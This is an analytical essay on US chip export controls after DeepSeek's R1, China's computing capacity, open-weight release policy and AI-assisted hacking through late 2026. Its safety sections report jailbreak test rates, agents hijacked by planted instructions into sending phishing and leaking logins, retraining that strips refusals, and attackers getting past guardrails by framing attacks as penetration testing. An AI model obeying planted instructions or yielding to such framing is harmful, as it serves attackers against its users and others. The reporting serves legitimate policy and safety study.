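In the ChinaTalk interview of December 2024, Heim said that the controls limit both the quality and the quantity of China's chips. Quality suffers because Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC was working at 3 nanometres, while a manufacturer without those machines might be stuck at 7. Heim estimated that this creates a four- to sixfold gap in chip performance. Smugglers can bring in some chips, but very large numbers are much harder to get.

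Both effects take years to build up, because a company keeps the chips it bought before a rule came into force. In *The Rise of DeepSeek*, a RAND commentary published eight days after R1, Heim (2025) argued that the controls had not yet had time to work. ChinaTalk ran the same text under the names of Heim and Huang. They wrote that China was still using data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips each, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. They argued that the real test would come when Chinese companies needed to expand or replace their data centres.

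The government also left gaps in the controls. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Heim, gives the example of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips depend on. News of a planned ban came out in July 2024, but the ban took effect only in December, and Chinese companies stockpiled the memory in the meantime. TSMC had also made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip components for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, Dutch and Japanese companies were still servicing the older machines in Chinese factories. Press reports said the share of usable chips on Huawei's AI production line had risen from 20% to 40% in a year.

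### The chips DeepSeek had

| Nvidia chip | American rule for sales to China | DeepSeek's stock |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Barred from October 2022 | A cluster of 10,000, bought before the ban; one report said 20,000 |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | 2,048 used to train V3; reports of 10,000 or more |
| H100 | Never legal | Alleged, about 10,000 |
| H20 | Legal when R1 came out | Reported, with many more on order |

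DeepSeek's cluster of A100s and its 2,048 H800s are well documented. The larger numbers come mostly from SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 50,000 Hopper chips of three types. Heim and Huang misreported this estimate as a cluster of 50,000 H800s, and Amodei spoke of 50,000 H100s in interviews before correcting himself. The type of chip matters because DeepSeek could have bought H800s and H20s legally, but any H100s must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. The rules also did not yet prevent DeepSeek from renting chips in foreign data centres.

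The H800 existed because of a flaw in the 2022 rule, which covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections but kept the arithmetic fast, and the H800 was about as good as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. The Commerce Department noticed the problem within a month, according to RAND, but did not fix it until October 2023.

Lin and Heim argue that if the department had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s. An H100 does 6.7 times as much computation as an H20, so pre-training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. DeepSeek could still have finished in 54 days with about 13,700 H20s. A better rule would have made V3 slower or more expensive to train, but probably would not have prevented it.

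### The argument that the controls had failed

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (January 29, 2025) gave the fullest version of this argument. It pointed to a thriving black market in chips and to the ease of using chips in another country over the internet. It mainly argued that "scarcity fosters innovation", because American engineers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers had no choice. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

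John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET made the claim more cautiously, writing that the shortage had "likely catalysed" some of DeepSeek's innovations, such as its memory management. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* described R1 as evidence of how quickly China could innovate around hardware restrictions.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which had been under export control for more than a year by then. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, was therefore wrong to say that the controls had fallen short because DeepSeek had not used export-controlled chips. If DeepSeek bought the chips before October 2023, the sale was legal, and the controls failed because they came too late.

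Some of DeepSeek's engineering looks like a response to the controls. Thibaut, in *What DeepSeek’s breakthrough says (and doesn’t say) about the ‘AI race’*, noted that the company had reportedly worked on moving data between H800s more efficiently, and slower connections were what distinguished the H800 from the H100. Such work mainly recovers performance lost to the controls, so a company with H100s gains less from it. But DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and memory savings help developers whichever chips they use, and developers had been pursuing both before the controls.

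### The replies

Lin and Heim answered that American companies also work constantly on efficiency. They wrote that if having few chips produced better research, start-ups would lead the field rather than the companies that had spent over $500 million on chips. Heim and Huang added that finding efficient methods takes a lot of trial and error, so DeepSeek may have needed its large A100 cluster to learn how to train V3 on a small one.

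"Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips," DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview before R1. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power to get the same result, with a factor of two due to weaker training methods and another factor of two due to less efficient use of data. This estimate measured how inefficient China's methods were, although Heim and Huang presented it as a fourfold shortage of computing power. V3's low training cost suggests that DeepSeek had since closed much of that efficiency gap.

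Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replied in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* by pointing out that both OpenAI's and DeepSeek's charts showed better results with more reinforcement learning and more computation per question. He argued that latecomers copy each advance cheaply, but the savings then benefit whoever has the most chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued similarly that if a small amount of computing achieved this much, a large amount would achieve far more.

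Brundage wanted the controls tightened, but he did not expect them to stop China. He wrote that DeepSeek would get more chips over the following years and that a growing share of them would be Chinese. He thought the United States might keep the best models and serve more people, while China, in second place, would still have very powerful AI.

Amodei had the most ambitious aim for the controls. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and probably to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, he argued, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time. He said the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would find it hard to hide ten billion.

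Amodei's argument answers the claim that R1 showed the controls had failed, since R1 took far fewer chips than the number he cared about. It also makes the controls hard to judge by any model from 2025. His claim that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than its American rivals is less convincing, because it relies on an unconfirmed figure of 50,000 chips and is hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint. If DeepSeek did have plenty of chips, scarcity did not drive its efficiency, but the controls had not caused much scarcity either.

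### American policy after R1

A week before R1's release, the Biden administration published its most ambitious export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. As Rhodium Group describes it, the framework sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained effectively barred, and everyone else faced caps and security conditions.

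The framework also put export controls on model weights for the first time. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of the most heavily trained closed models to many countries. Open weights were exempt, because an export licence does little to restrict a file that anyone can download. R1 exposed a limit to this approach. The framework could keep an American company's weights out of China, but a Chinese company had now published the weights of a model close to o1 for anyone to use, including people in countries whose chip purchases the framework would have capped.

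The rule was due to take effect on May 15, 2025. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal two days earlier.

The US government reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip twice in 2025. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the 2023 limits by reducing its arithmetic speed and keeping its fast memory. That makes it poor for training but good for running a reasoning model, which depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Heim, Amodei and Somala, in *Ban the H20*, all argued that controls aimed at training chips did not account for this. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, which stopped the sales. In July it allowed them again. According to SemiAnalysis, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the sales were needed to get China to resume shipments of critical materials.

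In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. But the Chinese government was already discouraging purchases. Hart (2026) reported in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers avoided American chips even when licences were available.

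On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, closing another gap almost two years after Brookings had pointed it out. Until then, Chinese companies could use chips abroad that they were not allowed to import, as McQue (2026) explained in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

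The five countries are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to *AI*, a newsletter summarizing reports from The Information and The New York Times (Parekh, 2026). Existing data centres there have 90 days to get a licence. Moonshot had relied on foreign data centres for most of its access to Nvidia chips, including for training Kimi K3, and has since dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China.

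Officials cited R1 mostly in the first weeks after its release. Trump described it as a wake-up call for Americans, but Brundage noted that he also said cheaper AI was in everyone's interest. Lutnick said at his confirmation hearing that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls. The November 2026 announcement mentions neither R1 nor DeepSeek. R1 made the controls' weaknesses better known, but there is little public evidence that it caused any particular rule.

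### China's computing power in late 2026

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and matched that to Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation. Together these do as much computation as about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

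SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Huawei Horinger site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Chinese site has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

The national totals are just as lopsided. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips. Each 910C is worth 0.76 H100s and each 910B half that, so together they equal about 920,000 H100s, less than Colossus 2 alone. The total of about 1.5 million chips also falls short of the millions that Amodei worried about, and the chips are weak by current standards. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each worth about 2.5 H100s, or more than three 910Cs.

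Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. The gap between the United States and China is smaller, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies own many Nvidia chips. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the US share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one.

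A shortage of chips, rather than of electricity or buildings, holds China back. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, but also expects Nvidia's lead in computation per gigabyte of memory to grow from about threefold to ninefold.

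DeepSeek has nonetheless moved part of its service to Chinese hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported on December 2 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. During a two-hour period, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens per second. DeepSeek's service delivered 20 to 22 tokens per second in early 2025, though with a different model.

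The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, of which only about 2,800 were new. The system had already processed and stored the other 97.2% from earlier requests, according to DeepSeek's figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report. DeepSeek did not say what share of its total traffic runs on Huawei chips, and the software it published also supports Nvidia's. Hart reported a plan for a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 newer Ascend chips, which would have more chips than Horinger.

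### Heim's prediction about deployment

Heim had predicted in the ChinaTalk interview that the controls would not soon stop a Chinese company from training a competitive model, but might leave it unable to offer that model to many people. After R1, he and Huang added that AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power for deployment, so a general shortage of chips would heavily affect deployment.

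The first half of the prediction was correct, since 2,048 chips were enough to train V3. The second half also looked right in the first few weeks. DeepSeek had trouble serving millions of new users, which Brundage attributed to the computing power reasoning models need. In February 2025 the company temporarily stopped accepting new payments from developers, citing a shortage of server capacity.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Heim and Huang acknowledged that sudden demand had also disrupted AI companies with more chips. DeepSeek's whole service soon ran on the equivalent of about 1,800 H800s, fewer than it had used to train V3. If it had anything like the reported 50,000 chips, it chose to use most of them for something else. People who could not reach DeepSeek's service could also use R1 through American hosts, which could buy any chip they liked, so the controls could limit DeepSeek's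 service without limiting the use of its model.

Later evidence suggests that training suffered at least as much. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model, while the company still served most of its tokens on Western hardware. Moonshot went abroad for Nvidia chips to train Kimi K3. Chinese chips have been easier to use for inference than for long training runs. An inference service can divide its users among many separate groups of chips, while a long training run needs thousands of chips to work together without failing.

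Chinese companies also reached far more people than the 1 million users in Heim's example. By September 2026, ByteDance's Doubao had 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. A single DeepSeek product, Harness, was processing 92 trillion tokens a day, according to a November headline on *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), a page from the Chinese business news service 第一财经. That is nearly 120 times what DeepSeek's whole service handled on the day it described in early 2025, although much of the input was probably stored from earlier requests.

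So Heim was right that chips would be scarce, but probably wrong that the shortage would limit deployment more than training. But this was not a clean test of his prediction, because the United States allowed sales of the H20, the chip best suited to deployment, for most of 2025, and Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad until November 2026. Nobody can count the customers Chinese companies might have gained with more hardware, though Huawei's unmet orders suggest there would have been some.

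The rule on remote access may now produce a better test, but other changes will make its effect hard to isolate. Parekh relays an estimate by DeepSeek researchers that if they could no longer distil American models, the best American models could lead the best Chinese ones by nine months, compared with three to six months now. Losing the ability to distil is a separate problem from losing chips.

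### What chip controls can do about published weights

These rules cannot reverse R1's release, because people around the world already have copies of its weights. Even if the United States banned all AI chip sales, the owner of a Mac with enough memory could still run the compressed version.

Chip export controls can limit how many copies of a model run at once. Heim and Huang distinguish between uses that need large-scale deployment, such as mass surveillance, and uses by a single person. A government that wanted a model to read an entire population's messages would need many chips, so a shortage could limit its surveillance. Export controls would make almost no difference to someone who wanted help with one attack.

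Export controls can also limit who trains the next model. The table shows how long two training runs would take if each data centre used all its operating chips as efficiently as DeepSeek used its H800s. That assumption is generous to Huawei, given the trouble DeepSeek had training on Huawei's chips.

| Training run | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V3's pre-training | 33 hours | 2.3 hours |
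| 100 times as much computation | 4.5 months | 10 days |

It is much too late for the controls to keep China from training a model like R1, but they still matter for a model that takes 100 times as much computation. A company with all of Horinger to itself could complete two such runs a year, with little time left for experiments, while a company with Colossus 2 could find a mistake, start again and finish within a month.

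## Safeguards and release policy for open weights

Chip controls do little to stop one person from using a published model for one attack, but the model may refuse to help. A company that runs a closed model can train it to decline dangerous requests and add a separate filter that checks each conversation. DeepSeek did both for R1, but the downloadable weights include only the trained refusals.

### DeepSeek's own safety tests

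DeepSeek's online service checks each user's message against a list of keywords. When it finds a match, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven safety rules, and it can withdraw the answer if V3 finds a violation. A copy of R1 on someone else's computer has no such filter unless the owner builds one. *DeepSeek-R1* includes the instructions for V3 and recommends that companies hosting the model set up a similar filter, but the MIT licence does not require it.

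To test the model with and without the filter, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labeled each answer as safe, unsafe or refused, and in a sample its labels matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then combined the questions with **jailbreaks**, instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training, from a collection of 2,232.

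| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to plain questions only slightly more often than GPT-4o, but jailbreaks more than tripled R1's rate of unsafe answers. With the filter on, unsafe answers were rarer for jailbreak prompts than for plain questions, probably because jailbreak prompts are easier to spot.

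The figures for the closed models include whatever filters their developers use, so the fair comparison with o1 as a service is R1 with its filter, which did slightly better. The row for R1 alone shows what someone gets by downloading the weights.

DeepSeek says that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because local copies lack a filter. That can't fully explain R1's vulnerability, because Qwen2.5 also has open weights and its result was close to Claude's. V3 has the same base model as R1 and gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers under jailbreaks, so something in R1's post-training seems to have left it unusually easy to manipulate. One possible cause, which DeepSeek did not test, is the short time it spent on reinforcement learning for safety. It trained a grader on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, but used it, like its other graders, only in the last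 400 steps.

Many answers counted as unsafe are not dangerous. Without its filter, R1 scored only 35% on HarmBench, a public safety test, and DeepSeek blamed questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. But without the filter, R1 also gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal activity, more than any other model in the comparison. DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well is true only with the filter on.

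In April 2025, more than two months after publishing R1's weights, DeepSeek collected some of the scores in its safety report. It may have run other tests before the release. The April results could help companies decide how to host R1, but they came too late to affect the decision to publish it.

### The American government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, published its own evaluation of DeepSeek models on September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three of them (the original R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

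R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, it still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. This weakness gives businesses a reason to be careful with R1, but it isn't evidence that R1 helps criminals, because the victim is an honest user of the model.

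CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had an interest in the outcome. Its announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But CAISI's jailbreak result agrees with DeepSeek's own, and DeepSeek had no reason to make R1 look worse than it was.

One of the four American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights. If the 8% is an average over all four, gpt-oss responded to at most about a third of the requests. Like the result for Qwen2.5, this suggests that developers can release the weights of a model that resists common jailbreaks. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, and a test that uses only prompts does not measure the effect of retraining.

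### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, published a harmless example of such retraining in February 2025. DeepSeek's models avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, or repeat its position on them. Perplexity trained R1 further to remove this behaviour and released the result as *R1 1776*.

According to eWeek, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 sensitive topics, wrote prompts that would draw censored answers, and trained R1 to answer them more openly. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 declined to forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan. Perplexity's version gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation against American companies.

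Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and language models as judges. It also checked whether the model could still reason and do mathematics, since retraining can damage other abilities.

Although political censorship and refusals to help with crimes are different behaviours, another company can change either through further training. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that fine-tuning could compromise R1's protections. Refusals in open-weight models therefore stop people who don't know how to change them or can't be bothered, who may be a large share of those who would misuse a model, but offer little protection against a determined group with some technical skill.

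### Was R1 dangerous?

The jailbreak tests measured whether R1 would answer dangerous questions, but not how useful its answers would be to a criminal. Even a model that answers every such question adds little danger if its answers are wrong or easy to find elsewhere.

Anthropic tests whether models will produce information relevant to biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks. In a ChinaTalk interview in February 2025, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested, with no blocks at all against generating such information. He also said that he did not think the models of the time were literally dangerous in this way, although later ones might be. News coverage focused on the first remark. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, did not publish the test, so outsiders could not check how hard the questions were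 or how good the answers were.

The usual way to judge such claims is by **marginal risk**, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this standard in 2024 and found that most research on the misuse of open models had not applied it. For example, a study that shows a model describing a pathogen needs a comparison group that uses a search engine.

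The tools available before R1 included o1, which OpenAI had judged could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but would not enable a novice to do so. R1 was slightly weaker than o1 on doctoral-level science questions, so it probably offered no more help. But OpenAI could block a user of o1 or withdraw the model, while DeepSeek could not stop anyone with a copy of R1 from using it. R1's marginal risk was therefore probably small in January 2025 and came mostly from the lack of such controls.

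Developers who assess the marginal risk of each release separately can miss how the risk accumulates. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 1% chance of success with a search engine, and each new open model adds a tenth of a percentage point. Each model adds little compared with its predecessor, but after ten releases the chance has doubled to 2%.

The test also covers only what a model can do on the day of its release. Later tools and training methods can make old weights more useful, as reasoning training did for V3-Base, and developers cannot take back weights they have released. A developer therefore has to judge what others might do with the model for as long as copies exist, which no benchmark can show.

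### Restricting powerful open releases

Some commentators concluded that governments should keep the most dangerous models from spreading at all. Toner explains their argument, then rejects it, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. They argue that AI is getting better at programming and scientific research, which will make it easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. In their view, some groups will certainly try, existing defences cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people.

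Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who works on AI policy, accepts all of this. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had concluded from it in March 2025 that governments should track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that could be seriously misused, and require safeguards. Toner objects that the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly, so keeping the ability out of everyone's hands means watching more and more people.

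She illustrates the point by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start with large enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a big garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective every year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even the real nuclear regime has required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was enforceable at all because weapons need enriched uranium, which is physically hard to get.

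R1 fits Toner's description well, since it came with a distilled version that beat o1-preview on AIME and could run on a good laptop.

A restriction also has to apply to the developer. An American law could stop OpenAI or Meta from publishing weights, and could perhaps make American websites remove a Chinese model, but it could not require DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, to keep its weights private. DeepSeek could post them on a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and anyone abroad who downloaded a copy could share it. If only the United States restricted open releases, people looking for an open model would have fewer American ones to choose from and just as many Chinese ones.

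Some American politicians tried to restrict users instead. On January 29, 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and lawyers pointed out that it might make downloading R1 a crime. In February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed banning DeepSeek's app from federal government devices. Texas, New York, Australia and Taiwan banned it from their own government devices. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

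The device bans and the Italian order addressed data privacy rather than misuse of the model. The app sends users' conversations to servers in China, which is a good reason to keep it off officials' phones. A downloaded copy of R1 sends nothing to DeepSeek. The bans protected government data but did not stop anyone from using a downloaded copy to plan a crime.

Only an agreement between the United States and China could bind developers in both countries. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether the two governments could work together against misuse of AI by such groups. The experts belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. China has some reason to cooperate, since a terrorist could use a Chinese open model against Chinese targets as easily as against American ones. But Chinese companies have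 gained users worldwide by publishing their models, so they would lose something under a strict agreement.

### Competing with American open models

A second group drew the opposite lesson from R1. They argued that if people are going to build on open models anyway, the United States should want them to use American ones. Developers and researchers tend to stay with the models their tools already support, so the country that supplies those models gains influence, and its companies can at least test them before release. The CAISI evaluation gives this argument some support. It found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, although one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar work. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives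 as the American models.

On January 31, 2025, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the top priority. On August 5, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

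Between those dates, on July 23, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. The plan lets each developer decide whether to publish weights, but it encourages open models, partly because they could become global standards in business and research. This support might have surprised an American company that, a month before R1 came out, worried that Washington would discourage open releases. The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the September report.

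An American open model is as impossible to recall as a Chinese one, and criminals can use either. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests because of this risk. In one set of experiments, its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious owner might achieve. They reported that the retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk.

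This type of test addresses Nesov's complaint from September 2024 that evaluations of a released model miss what others can later train it to do. It also improves on DeepSeek's published safety tests, which covered R1 without further training. However, it can only estimate the effects of methods the developer knows about.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models, including Chinese ones released after R1, and concluded that it might slightly extend what open models can do in biology but would not greatly advance it. Each open release therefore makes the next one easier to justify on the grounds that it adds little marginal risk, whichever country it comes from.

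Chinese developers adopted different release policies after R1. Baidu, whose chief executive had long defended closed models, published weights for its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025. Moonshot had kept Kimi k1.5 closed but published K2's weights in July. That September, Alibaba offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services, while it continued to publish smaller models. DeepSeek kept publishing weights.

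These choices look more commercial than ideological. A company trying to catch up can use an open release to win developers, and has less to lose by giving its model away. Once customers will pay for its best model, it has a reason to keep that one closed. If so, the supply of Chinese open models depends partly on how well their developers do as businesses, and foreign governments should not assume that it will last.

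### Preparing before an ability becomes cheap

Another response was to accept that AI abilities spread and to prepare for the effects. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, eight months before R1 came out. They wrote that as the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to control which models get built and who can use them, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They recommended also adopting policies that assume an ability will spread and reduce the harm it does. Heim, a co-author, also supported compute thresholds and chip controls, so he evidently saw the two approaches as compatible.

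R1 supported the first part of their argument by adding a leading developer outside American jurisdiction.

Toner argues that the best closed models show what anyone will be able to do with a cheap model some time later. She calls the interval an **adaptation buffer** because governments and companies can use it to prepare. For example, if a closed model becomes able to help a beginner break into a power grid, the grid's operators have until open models reach the same level to repair their systems.

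The preparations do not have to involve AI. Toner suggests helping infrastructure operators improve security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples, since she is not an expert in infrastructure security or biosecurity. She also supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer, including keeping new leading models closed for a while and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

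The main difficulty is time. For o1's mathematics, the interval was about four months, which is too short for a country to rebuild its hospitals' computer systems. Preparation can start before the first model has an ability if testers see it coming. Toner thought this point had already arrived for biology, because OpenAI had reported that its deep research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But she admitted the approach could fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive at once. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no interval.

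Some people reply that defenders can stay ahead of attackers because the best models are closed, so defenders will always have better AI. Toner expects this to work in some cases but does not want to rely on it. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software doesn't help the hospital if nobody there has time to fix them.

Toner's argument concerns deliberate misuse and does not cover AI systems that act against human control. It is also compatible with chip controls, which she thinks are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can build the huge clusters used to train leading models.

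### Openness as a benefit

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in January 2025 that R1 was a victory of open models over closed ones, and that people who saw it as a Chinese victory over the United States were misreading it. He pointed out that DeepSeek had built on published research and open software, and that everyone else could now build on DeepSeek's work.

Much of what researchers know about how reasoning training works comes from experiments on open base models. Open weights also let a hospital or law firm use a reasoning model without sending confidential documents to another company. They also allowed Perplexity to remove political censorship from R1, so users who disliked it did not have to wait for DeepSeek to do so.

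Scrutiny has limits when only the weights are open. Without DeepSeek's training data, outsiders can observe a bias in R1 but often can't trace its source. Faults are also harder to fix in R1 than in a closed model, where the company can fix a jailbreak for all its users at once. Every host and every owner of a copy of R1 has to install the fix, and some of them will prefer the faulty version.

Letting anyone run and alter a model creates both the benefits of openness and the risk of misuse. Whether the benefits outweigh the risk therefore depends on how much harm people do with open models in practice. In 2025 there was little public evidence about this.

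### Misuse by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 there was much more evidence, mostly from hacking. It centred on Artex, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A user describes a goal in words, and Artex has AI agents plan and carry out the steps. It can use almost any language model.

A Chinese security engineer published Artex in August 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that criminals and state-backed groups were using it by November, and that some break-ins took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the alert, in which the FBI says attackers stole personal information about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. On December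 6, Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, reported that officials had tied the tool to breaches at both agencies.

The developer removed the Artex software from GitHub in October, but modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition kept circulating. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Withdrawing published model weights would have just as little effect.

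The FBI's alert contains the most direct evidence about open models. Its analysis of attacker-controlled copies of Artex found that Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributed this to the models' ability, low cost, and lack of visible guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing. That fits the earlier tests, in which DeepSeek's models were easy to manipulate, though the Flash models are much newer than R1.

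But the FBI does not say whether the attackers ran these models from downloaded weights or paid for an online service. The open weights made no difference if the attackers used DeepSeek's own service, where DeepSeek could have closed their accounts. Closing accounts would not have stopped attackers who ran their own copies. At least some attackers used online services, since Amazon found groups stealing login credentials for AI models and using that access to search for more credentials.

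Attackers used closed models too. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect in the bank attacks used Anthropic's Claude Code as well as Artex. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) also links DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to the case. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identified DeepSeek and another commercial model in a separate espionage campaign. Without open models, these attackers would have lost a cheap option but would still have had others.

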